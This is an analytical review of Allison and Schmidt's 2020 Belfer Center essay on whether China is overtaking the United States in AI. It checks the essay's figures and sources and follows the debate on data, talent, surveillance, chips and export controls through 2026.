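# Allison and Schmidt's "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?"

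## The essay, its authors and its argument

The Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* is an August 2020 essay by the political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They argue that China has already caught up with the United States in using artificial intelligence, and that it will pull ahead soon after 2025 unless Americans change course. The Belfer Center studies science and international affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School. Allison taught government at the school and had earlier run the centre.

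Allison and Schmidt wrote more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and they had simpler technology in mind than a reader would today. They use "AI" to cover "big data, machine learning and multiple related technologies", and their first examples are a navigation app that finds a way through heavy traffic, Amazon's product suggestions and chess programs. They go on to discuss mostly face recognition, speech recognition, mobile payments and drones.

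Allison studied war and crisis before he turned to AI. In *Destined for War*, he asks whether America and China can escape what he calls Thucydides's trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He and Schmidt apply the same idea to AI.

Schmidt had run Google, and by 2020 he was advising the government. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to work out how to keep the United States ahead. Jonathan Vanian's Fortune article *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (2020) reports that he also chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and mentions his investments in AI start-ups and his huge holding in Google's parent company, Alphabet. Vanian thought that Schmidt and like-minded politicians appeared to be stoking fear of China partly to get more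 public money for AI research. Schmidt had already given much the same warning about China in November 2017, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Allison and Schmidt's story begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Most Chinese, they write, had been confident that no machine could master Go, and the defeat became China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like America's at the first Soviet satellite. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national AI plan. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* summarizes its targets as catching up by 2020, achieving major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming a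 global leader by 2030.

Many Americans learned this story from Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, whose book *AI Superpowers* (2018) became a bestseller. Allison and Schmidt rely heavily on his book, and Lee also showed Allison round Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. They mention in passing that Lee's fund is among the leading investors in Chinese AI start-ups, which means their main guide to China's rise had a financial interest in it.

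### One text, two bylines

Allison had already published almost the same text under his name alone, as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* in The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. It must date from the last two months of 2019, because Allison places AlphaGo's victory three years in the past and quotes a speech that the defense secretary, Mark Esper, gave on 5 November 2019. Allison's *The Clash of AI Superpowers*, on pages 11 to 24 of the magazine's January 2020 issue, is apparently the print version.

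In the first version, Allison wrote that he had spent a year working with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", and he closed by thanking a technology leader who "has requested anonymity". The Belfer Center version omits the anonymous leader, lists Schmidt as Allison's co-author, and describes the two as having collaborated for a year. Both versions credit the technologist with "decades of experience advancing frontier technologies". These parallels strongly suggest that the leader was Schmidt, but neither text confirms it.

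The revision changed little else. Allison and Schmidt updated some dates and added 58 footnotes, but they kept the passages that refer to Schmidt in the third person. Both versions quote "former Google CEO Eric Schmidt" for the view that the Soviet Union, with the data tools of today's Amazon, "might well have won the Cold War". Both also name him as chair of the NSCAI and offer advice meant to help its work. This merely looks odd in the 2020 version, which has Schmidt on the byline. But if the inference is right, readers in 2019 had no way of knowing that the man quoted as an outside authority had helped to shape the article.

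### The claims and the forecast

Allison and Schmidt open with four claims.

1. China is already a "full-spectrum peer competitor": it matches the United States in putting AI to use, both in business and in national security. Many in American national security circles insist that it can never be more than a "near-peer", and they are wrong.
2. For the Chinese Communist Party (which Allison and Schmidt shorten to "the Party") AI is "mission critical". Since the Soviet collapse Americans have assumed that authoritarian governments fail in the end. AI might let the Party escape that fate, and even give it a model of government to offer other countries.
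3. Machines far more intelligent than people would bring special dangers, and meeting them will take an effort like the one that went into preventing nuclear war after 1945.
4. China's size, data collection and determination have closed the gap over the past decade and are on course to carry it past the United States in the next. Americans can still win if they mobilise.

Allison and Schmidt give their forecast near the end. Their "best judgment" is that, if nothing changes, the United States will "maintain a narrow lead over the next five years" and China will then "catch up and pass us quickly thereafter". The National Interest version has the same sentence, so the five years end in late 2024 or August 2025, depending on which version's publication date one counts from.

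This forecast is hard to test. It is conditional, so an American revival would not refute it, and Allison and Schmidt never name a measure that would show China had passed the United States. They support the claim of parity with six groups of indicators, from consumer products to talent, but do not say which of these China would have to lead in, or by how much. They say they worry that China will overtake the United States "in applying AI", which is narrower than the "supremacy" in the title.

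That narrower wording matters because Allison and Schmidt distinguish between applying known methods widely, which they call implementation, and inventing new ones, which they call breakthroughs. Their example of a breakthrough is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most modern AI. If the 2020s turn out to be an era of implementation, they write, China has the advantage because success will depend on the quantity of good data. China's data advantage comes from having more people to collect data from, a public more willing to trade privacy for security, and plenty of cheap labour to clean the records. The United States has the advantage if breakthroughs decide the matter, since half of the field's stars work for American companies, which can recruit from the whole world. The forecast therefore in effect assumes that implementation will matter more, but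 they give no real argument for this assumption.

Allison and Schmidt concede several advantages to the United States. They expect it to keep its lead over the coming decade in enterprise software (business tools for jobs such as billing), advanced semiconductors and quantum computing. They also grant that it has the very best researchers, the head start that let Google and Facebook lead worldwide, and a business culture that rewards disruptive invention. The concession on semiconductors looks like the largest, since advanced chips supply the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Allison and Schmidt treat it as minor because, in their view, "brain power matters more than computing power".

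### Why AI would strengthen the Party

The argument about Party rule is the most unusual part of the essay, and it works by analogy with American business.

Allison and Schmidt start from how digital companies grow. They borrow the idea of a hub firm, a company such as Facebook or Alibaba at the centre of a huge network, from Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani, two Harvard Business School professors. Computer processing power doubles about every two years, which makes anything digital steadily more productive. Each new user adds to the value of the network at almost no cost. The more transactions run through a hub, the more economic power it gains. A hub in one sector therefore enters the next with an advantage, as WeChat did when it moved from messaging into payments.

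Law limits this process in the West. The business historian Alfred Chandler wrote about the "visible hand" of large corporations, and Allison and Schmidt take from him the idea that firms build monopolies where no law restrains them. Western constitutions also restrain governments. The Party faces no such limits, so it can take the methods that made hub firms dominant and apply them to a whole society.

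Allison and Schmidt compare what AI does for American companies with what it could do for the Chinese Communist Party. Facebook learns what each of its 2.4 billion users cares about and sells advertisers the chance to persuade them. Amazon has over a hundred million Prime members to recruit, keep and manage, as Xi Jinping has some ninety million Party members. Amazon's algorithms give its members more of what they want, learn from how they browse and buy, and catch rule-breakers. Allison and Schmidt suppose that Amazon's founder will soon also use AI to spot dangerous young rivals early. Xi's dangerous rival is opposition from within, and the same tools would help him find it. They conclude that AI will raise military power and investors' returns in both countries, but that it "profoundly strengthens the governance system in only one country". They add that Party control speeds up AI and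 AI tightens Party control, in a "positive feedback loop".

The analogy makes it plausible that a government like China's would want these tools, but the argument also depends on the tools working on a population, and Allison and Schmidt offer no evidence that they do. Their footnotes to this part cite Chandler, the *Harvard Business Review*, Xi's speeches and remarks by Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, none of which concern a Chinese system in use.

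The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne disputed the general idea that AI favours central power. Their article appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2020, so it responds to Allison's earlier version. Allison and Schmidt cite it in the Belfer Center version, but only on the American advantage in breakthroughs, without addressing its argument about centralisation.

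Frey and Osborne base that argument on a failed prediction. In 1923 Charles Steinmetz, a celebrated engineer at General Electric, forecast that electricity would make society more collectivist, because only a socialist system could manage the interdependence that a national grid would create. The American government did fund rural electricity cooperatives from 1936, but Frey and Osborne argue that the most important change came from competing companies experimenting on the factory floor. Engineers stopped driving every machine from one central power source and gave each its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of production, and mass production followed. Frey and Osborne expect AI to need the same decentralized trial and error, which a state that censors the internet and rewards conformity will tend to suppress.

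This is a good answer to anyone who thinks autocracies are natural innovators, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI helps an autocracy stay in power, since a technology can spread through decentralised tinkering and still be very useful to the police. Historical analogies will not settle that claim either way. Testing it requires data on what Chinese police forces bought and what happened next.

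### Testing the feedback loop

In *AI-tocracy*, four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) collected such data and tested both halves of the loop on face recognition in China. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They matched these by prefecture, the level of local government below the province, to nearly three million government purchasing contracts and to the products of 7,837 face-recognition firms.

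Police forces respond to unrest by buying AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so the economists also looked only at unrest predicted from the weather, which affects whether people protest. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

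It is harder to establish whether the purchases work, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures reacted to weather that usually brings people out. An extra standard deviation of accumulated police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought surveillance cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. The estimate for police AI is not very precise, though, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

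The other half of the loop is the effect of repression on innovation. The economists followed firms after their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, such a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The firm's chance of starting to export roughly tripled, rising by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out.

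One reason may be the data that come with police work. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared firms whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many surveillance cameras per head with firms whose first came from a prefecture with few. They had circulated the study as a working paper (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2020) in the month the Belfer Center published the essay. All the firms had police contracts, so political connections and prestige should matter less to the result, and the two groups had been on similar paths before the contracts. Over three years the firms in camera-rich places released about 1.9 more commercial products, or 20.2 percent above their earlier output, and 2.9 more government products, or 51.9 percent. Algorithms trained on police video can evidently be put to commercial uses as well, such as tracking shoppers.

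The economists did not see what data each firm received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras that local governments had bought. They also used a neural network to sort software into government and commercial products. Its median accuracy was 72 percent, so the split is rough. Neither problem seems likely to have created the pattern, which held up when they counted only major releases and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai.

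Allison and Schmidt were broadly right about the loop for face recognition in the 2010s, and there is better evidence for it than they had. The result does not necessarily extend to AI in general. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, or its AI innovation mainly on repression. They could not check whether the boom in face recognition drew talent and money away from other fields. They also describe the new products as mostly "micro-inventions", small advances on a known technology. In Allison and Schmidt's terms that is implementation, where they already gave China the edge, so it does not resolve Frey and Osborne's doubts about breakthroughs.

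## The evidence that China is a peer, and how well the sources support it

Face recognition also provided some of Allison and Schmidt's best evidence for their wider claim that China had already caught up with the United States in applying AI. They grouped the "leading indicators" for this claim under six headings: products, financial markets, research and patents, international competitions, talent, and the national environment for AI companies. These are the main figures from the Belfer Center version.

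| Group | Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Mobile payment users | 900 million (WeChat Pay) | 22 million (Apple Pay) |
| Products | Users of speech technology | 700 million (iFlytek) | 375 million (Siri) |
| Products | Top five commercial drone brands | 3 | 1 |
| Products | Top four brands for 5G networks | 2 | 0 |
| Finance | Share of AI venture capital, "2018" | 50% | 40% |
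| Research and patents | AI patents filed in 2018 | 2.5 times the US number | |
| Research and patents | Machines among the 500 fastest supercomputers | 219 | 116 |
| Competitions | Top five places in a 2018 face recognition test | 5 | 0 |
| Competitions | Gold medals, school informatics olympiad | 84 | 52 |
| Talent | STEM graduates a year | 1.3 million | 300,000 |
| Talent | Computer science graduates a year | 185,000 | 65,000 |
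| National environment | People willing to share data for each one unwilling | about 5 | about 1 |

Allison and Schmidt give the most space to products. WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service, lets people buy coffee, borrow, invest and give to charity, and Tencent's AI systems can use the resulting records to judge who is creditworthy. Allison and Schmidt put Chinese mobile payments at $19 trillion in 2018, 50 times the American total. DJI had 70 percent of the world drone market. Huawei had 28 percent of the market for telecom equipment, almost as much as its two largest rivals combined.

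The other groups of evidence also suggest that China is a peer. Nine of the twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese, up from two five years earlier. Chinese universities took the top three places in an international flying-robot contest. Of Chinese students who went abroad, 80% now came home, up from 5% three decades earlier. Xi Jinping had set targets for AI and funded them, while American companies faced privacy law, possible antitrust action and a public that distrusted government.

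### Checking the figures

The most serious error is dating 2017 funding figures to 2018. Allison and Schmidt write that Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, and American start-ups two-fifths. They cite MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*, but "last year" in that title means 2017. China took 48 percent of that year's $15.2 billion, and the United States took 38 percent.

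The difference matters because the order reversed in 2018. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a 2019 think-tank comparison, puts Chinese start-ups ahead in 2017, with an estimated $8.1 billion to the Americans' $6.2 billion, but far behind in 2018, with $5.4 billion to $10.7 billion. ABI Research, a market research firm, put the American share for 2018 at 52.3 percent, according to FutureCIO's *The race to hoard the biggest AI arsenal continues*.

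Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also reports, in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, that Chinese AI investment boomed until 2017 and then fell sharply. In 2019, American companies attracted $25.2 billion, or 64 percent of the disclosed world total, and Chinese companies attracted $5.4 billion. His figures include mergers and acquisitions, and the underlying study, CSET's *Tracking AI Investment*, shows that including them lowers China's share.

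One estimate conflicts with this evidence. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, also from CSET, cite a report that Chinese AI companies raised $55.8 billion in 2018, more than double the year before. But they also cite a 2017 total of $7.3 billion, so the two figures must cover different kinds of funding. Most of the evidence suggests that Allison and Schmidt mistook the peak of a Chinese boom for the normal state of the market, and were still making that mistake in August 2020.

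Allison and Schmidt misdescribe the survey behind their privacy comparison. They write that even for uses that would "clearly improve public health and safety", Americans split evenly between people very willing and very unwilling to share personal data, while in China the willing outnumber the unwilling five to one. The survey, by the market research company GfK (2017), asked internet users whether they would share data such as health, financial or driving records "in exchange for benefits or rewards like lower costs or personalized service". It did not ask about public health or safety. In China, 38 percent firmly agreed and 8 percent firmly disagreed, compared with 25 and 23 percent in the U.S. Around half the people in each country chose an answer in between. Allison and Schmidt give the American figures and the correct wording in a footnote.

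This is decent evidence that Chinese consumers are more willing than Americans to trade data for a discount. But it barely supports the claim Allison and Schmidt use it for, that many Chinese embrace what Americans would call a surveillance state.

Allison and Schmidt's supercomputer count was one edition out of date, which hurt their case. They credit China with 219 of the world's 500 fastest machines and the U.S. with 116, citing the November 2019 announcement from TOP500, a project that ranks the machines twice a year. In that announcement, TOP500 counted 227 Chinese machines and 118 American ones; the Chinese figure of 219 was six months old.

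Allison and Schmidt left out more important facts about the Top500 list. American machines were larger on average and supplied 37.8 percent of the list's computing power, against China's 31.9 percent. The title of the announcement ends "US Holds on to Performance Advantage." Most of the Chinese systems were web and cloud machines, according to HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019). The United States had 39 of the hundred fastest machines and China had nine. Intel processors ran 470 of the 500, so at least 197 of China's 227 machines depended on an American chip company.

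Allison and Schmidt are right that China's fastest listed machine ran entirely on Chinese processors. HPCwire also reports that China had kept one or two systems off the list for political reasons, and that with them it would have had the top machine and led the full list in total performance.

Allison and Schmidt's boldest claim about products, that Chinese companies beat American ones at speech technology in every language, including English, has the weakest sources. Their figure for iFlytek's users comes from the company's own press release for a trade show. For the claim that iFlytek regularly beats Google, Microsoft and others in competitions, they cite a blog post by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who is also their source for the $19 trillion in mobile payments. They also mention a Stanford contest in which Chinese teams did well, but it tested reading, not speech. Finally, they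 say that Baidu, the Chinese search company, matched human speech recognition a year before Microsoft, but they give no source. According to *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, Baidu's former chief scientist, Andrew Ng, directed its AI research from Sunnyvale, California, so it is not obvious which country should get the credit.

Allison and Schmidt name the wrong player in their passage on Go. They write that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2017, and that Tencent's program Fine Art beat him eight months later after giving him a two-move start. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, as they write in an earlier footnote. The player it beat in May 2017 was Ke Jie, who is Chinese and was then ranked first in the world. Ke was also the player who lost the handicap game to Fine Art in January 2018, as the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones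 handicap* confirms.

The result is just as impressive after the correction. Fine Art had been giving professionals a two-stone handicap all week and had won 30 of 34 games. According to TechNode's *Tencent's Fine Art wins Computer Go UEC Cup* (2017), Tencent said its algorithm resembled AlphaGo's, so the episode is a good example of how fast a Chinese company could reproduce a foreign breakthrough.

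At least one of the paper's mistakes favours the United States rather than China. Allison and Schmidt write, without a source, that more than half of the world's 7.5 billion people speak English, and they count this as an American advantage. The usual estimates are between one and two billion speakers.

### Papers and patents

For research, Allison and Schmidt had a much better source, but they made it sound more certain than it was. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni analysed over two million AI papers for the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They projected that, if current trends continued, China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020, and the top 1% by 2025. Allison and Schmidt dropped the condition and wrote that by 2025 the United States "will fall to second" in the top 1%.

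Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, fitted growth curves to decades of English-language AI papers. By their estimates, Chinese output grew by about a third a year until it caught up with American output in 2008 or 2009, then by less than a tenth a year, close to the American rate. Extending the earlier curve would have greatly overestimated later Chinese output.

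The three RAND Corporation researchers had no citation data, so they couldn't test the Allen Institute's projection directly. They objected to measuring research by country at all, because a paper by a Chinese citizen at an American university counts as American, and a published method is equally useful to readers in both countries. On the other side, Cady and Etzioni fairly pointed out that citations take time to build up, so a 2019 count may have understated China's recent work.

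Patents are weaker evidence, and here Allison and Schmidt do tell readers to take the raw numbers "with a grain of salt". A good reason for caution is that applicants who filed first in China sought protection elsewhere for only 4 percent of their AI patents, compared with 32 percent for those who filed first in the United States, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Filing abroad costs money, so applicants tend to do it for inventions they think are worth protecting.

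### Graduates, totals and rates

Allison and Schmidt give no source for their graduate totals, but suppose the totals are right. China then produces more than four times as many STEM graduates (in science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as the United States. It also has about four times as many people. With 1.4 billion Chinese and a quarter as many Americans, which are the essay's own figures, the sums are short:

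- **STEM:** 1.3 million graduates among 1.4 billion people is 0.93 per thousand in China. In the United States, 300,000 among 350 million is 0.86 per thousand.
- **Computer science:** 185,000 graduates is about 13 per 100,000 people in China. In the United States, 65,000 is about 19 per 100,000.

China and the United States train scientists and engineers at almost the same rate, and the United States trains computer scientists at a rate about 40 percent higher than China's.

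The right comparison depends on the question. Allison and Schmidt are justified in using totals if the question is what a country can do with its engineers. The number of farmers and shopkeepers in a country doesn't affect whether a company can hire ten thousand programmers there, or whether an army can find a few hundred very good ones. Software is also easy to copy, so a larger workforce can build more of it and everyone at home can use the result.

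Rates matter for judging how well a country teaches or how far a technology has spread through its economy. China's engineers also have to serve a population four times as large as America's, including its hospitals, factories and local governments. Allison and Schmidt present the graduate numbers as a sign of "the investment China has made in cultivating talent", which is a claim about effort and should be measured by a rate. By their own figures, China is making about the same effort per person as the United States in STEM and less in computer science.

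Neither measure is a good guide to quality. Imbrie and colleagues thought that the education of Chinese graduates might not be comparable. The United States also had more AI specialists in total. The Center for Data Innovation reports 28,536 AI researchers there in 2017 and 18,232 in China. Of the top tenth worldwide, ranked by how much they publish and how often others cite them, 5,158 were in the United States and 977 in China. It was also unclear whether the best graduates were going home. Allison and Schmidt's figure of four in five returning covers Chinese students in general. Imbrie and colleagues found no clear trend yet of more Chinese graduate students returning from the United States, and noted that many AI graduates still chose to work abroad.

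### What the indicators measure

China's lead in mobile payments remains after adjusting for population. WeChat Pay's 900 million users were nearly two-thirds of China's population, while Apple Pay's 22 million were about 6 percent of Americans. CNBC's *Mobile payments have barely caught on in the US* (2019) reports a similar gap found by the management consultancy Bain, with more than 80 percent of Chinese consumers using mobile payments and no major American app reaching 10 percent.

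This has little to do with AI, because Americans already had cards. In a given month 70 percent of them used a credit card and 61 percent a debit card, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Americans Embracing Mobile Payments?*. In remarks that the technology site Cult of Mac reproduced, Arieh Levi, an analyst at the research firm CB Insights, said mobile payment had caught on in places where there "weren't really established legacy players already". Paying by phone was a much bigger improvement on cash than on a card. Apple Pay is also a poor stand-in for all American mobile payments, since even the Starbucks app had slightly more users. On Pew Charitable Trusts' broader definition, 56 percent of Americans had made at least one mobile payment in the past year.

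Payments could still matter indirectly if the data they generate improves AI, though critics of the essay dispute that more data makes AI better. But that would make WeChat Pay a possible cause of future strength in AI, while Allison and Schmidt list it as a sign of present strength.

Several of their other product indicators have the same weakness of reflecting factors other than AI. Huawei's sales show that it was good at making telecom equipment. DJI's drones did use computer vision, but a 70 percent market share also reflects price and manufacturing skill, so it doesn't measure how much the software contributed. The value of Chinese internet companies owes a lot to the size of their home market.

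The indicators that do measure AI ability are the ones where systems or researchers are judged by a common standard. These include the face recognition test, the Go games and, with the reservations above, highly cited papers. The face recognition result is particularly good evidence because an American government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the test, although Allison and Schmidt cite the result from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Yitu took the top two places, SenseTime the next two and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute the fifth.

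### How much of the case survives

Allison and Schmidt say that each area has "competing considerations" and that a more comprehensive assessment would have to examine every one at length. Allison later published a longer comparison, *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021). People who were more careful with the numbers also supported their general impression. Imbrie and colleagues thought the United States had the edge in hardware, talent and basic research, but still judged that Chinese companies rivalled and arguably surpassed American ones, and that China excelled in commercial applications. In 2020 China passed the United States in its share of citations to AI journal articles, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Report Competition Grows Between China and US*, although American researchers still led in conference papers.

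The agreement among so many indicators helps their case, but less than it might seem to. Users, graduates and patents all tend to rise with population, so China's leads on all three are not fully independent evidence. The choice of indicators also matters a great deal. The Center for Data Innovation, which also used six categories, found China ahead in adoption and data, and the United States ahead in talent, research, business development and hardware. Its overall score favoured the United States by 44.2 to 32.3, and by 58.2 to 17.5 after adjusting for the size of the workforce. The think tank used its own judgement to weight those scores, so they shouldn't be taken too literally, and it too thought China was catching up fast. But it found an American lead using much the same sort of evidence, including the same count of 219 Chinese supercomputers to 116 American ones.

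That leaves a reasonable case that by 2020 China was a peer in some commercial applications, and ahead in face recognition. The "full-spectrum" claim is much harder to defend, because Allison and Schmidt apply it to national security as well, and their six groups contain almost nothing about military AI except that the US Army used to buy DJI drones. They reason that commercial strength indicates military strength because both armed forces are adapting products from private companies. Arnold's figures in Brookings give this some support, since companies focused on military and government uses attracted about 1 percent of disclosed AI investment in the United States and even less in China. But an army also has to get the technology into service and supply it with usable data. Imbrie and colleagues wrote that the American military had better sensors and wider coverage than its rivals, but that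 much of the data it collected was scattered across separate systems or in an unusable form. Allison and Schmidt offer no comparable information about China's forces.

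## Data, talent or computing power: the critics and the record to 2026

Most critics accepted that China was strong in AI but disagreed with Allison and Schmidt about what would decide the next decade. Allison and Schmidt expected it to be data and large numbers of engineers, while Frey and Osborne expected it to be invention. Computing power has since mattered more than either pair expected.

### Is data like oil?

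Allison and Schmidt called China "the Saudi Arabia of the twenty-first century's most valuable commodity", meaning data, and credited the idea to Kai-Fu Lee's book. They added, without citing a source, that China already had far more data in total than the United States. Their most striking example was face recognition, where the Party had given China's top four firms access to photos of over 1.4 billion citizens. One venture capitalist guessed that Chinese firms had a million times more images than American ones.

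The oil metaphor annoyed people who worked on the subject. Cowhey and Shirk (2021), in *The Danger of Exaggerating China's Technological Prowess*, used it as their first example of how a poor grasp of a technology leads to bad policy. Data from one job are often useless for another, whereas oil will run almost any engine. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, said in remarks that CSET republished that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Matheny also sat on the NSCAI, so the objection came from a member of Schmidt's own commission. Frey and Osborne made the same point, arguing that surveillance footage won't help anyone discover a drug or build a self-driving car.

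Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, broke the data advantage into five parts in 2019. According to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, he judged the two countries level on quantity, China ahead on depth (how much of a person's life the records cover) and access, and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. His framework rested on few measurements, but the tie on quantity is easy to believe because American companies collect data all over the world. Allison and Schmidt count 2.4 billion Facebook users, a billion more than the population of China. WeChat's billion users were almost all Chinese, and a face recognition system trained only on Chinese faces may struggle with other people's.

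The critics had the stronger argument, but they overstated it. Frey and Osborne wrote that China's disregard for privacy helped it to snoop on its citizens "but not much else". Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras raised firms' commercial output by a fifth, which suggests that surveillance data do have other uses, at least in related products.

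The second overstatement only became clear later. A language model trained on web pages, books and computer code can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine, so text was close to a general-purpose resource after all. But most of that text was public, so Chinese and American companies could download the same pages, and having 1.4 billion citizens under surveillance gave China no better access to them.

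Data quality has also mattered, as Sheehan expected. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its developers achieved this by removing duplicates and choosing their training text carefully.

### Why computing power came to matter

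Allison and Schmidt's claim that "brain power matters more than computing power" was reasonable for the technology they had in mind. A good team with good data could build a face recognition system without an enormous data centre, but not a large language model.

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. For each piece, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, three months before the Belfer Center version appeared. It had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion pieces of text, so its training took roughly

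6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

One A100, then Nvidia's newest AI chip, would have needed about 80 years for that computation at a realistic speed, or a month if a thousand of them shared the work. Developers kept buying chips because they found that larger networks and more text made the models better at almost everything. They also needed more chips to run the models for customers and to let researchers try out ideas. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

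About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These October 2026 estimates are from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, which based them on customs records.

Chinese companies own a smaller share than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, against about 25% for Google alone. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

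### What export controls did

In his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) describes how American policy contributed to this gap. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese company TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had nearly 41%, about half of it Huawei's.

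Huawei can't make up the shortfall yet. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. AI chips also need very fast memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

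China's leading model builders have also repeatedly described access to computing power as a core constraint on competing at the frontier, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*.

Money is part of the explanation too. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan. The United States would probably have had more computing power even without controls, though surely by a smaller margin.

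Washington has since loosened the controls. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, which could allow up to a million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Chan also thinks the controls may speed up China's own chip industry in the long run.

Brain power has not stopped mattering, because Chinese labs have used it to get more out of the chips they have. Chan describes several of their methods:

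- **Mixture of experts:** the model sends each piece of text through only some of its parameters, so a very large network costs less to run.
- **Sparse attention:** the model compares each word with a selection of the earlier words instead of all of them.
- **Quantization:** the model stores its numbers less precisely. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, built one of its Kimi models to use only four bits for each.
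- **Distillation:** developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of doing this to its models on a large scale.

American labs use these techniques too, but need them less. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, and points to original work in Chinese labs' published papers. The labs with the most chips have stayed ahead, but Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, which is hard to explain if only chips matter.

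### Who is better at implementation?

Language models don't fit neatly into Allison and Schmidt's division between implementation and breakthroughs. Google researchers described the basic design, the transformer, in a public paper in 2017. Much of the later work applied this known method on a huge scale, which is close to what Allison and Schmidt called implementation and expected China to win. But American companies led this work, and it depended far more on chips than on private data.

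Implementation can also mean getting a technology into ordinary firms, hospitals and government offices. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks China is bad at this. Allison and Schmidt had cited his testimony for the targets in China's AI plan, but his research on what he calls China's "diffusion deficit" supports the opposite conclusion. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he repeats his main example, that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate even though China has giant cloud companies such as Alibaba. He also finds China well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. This counts against the part of the "full-spectrum" claim for which Allison and Schmidt had the least evidence.

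Cloud adoption is an indirect measure, since a factory can run an AI model on its own machines, but it suits the question because it covers businesses in general. Allison and Schmidt's indicators mostly describe the biggest and most successful companies, and a country can have several of those while most of its firms barely use the technology.

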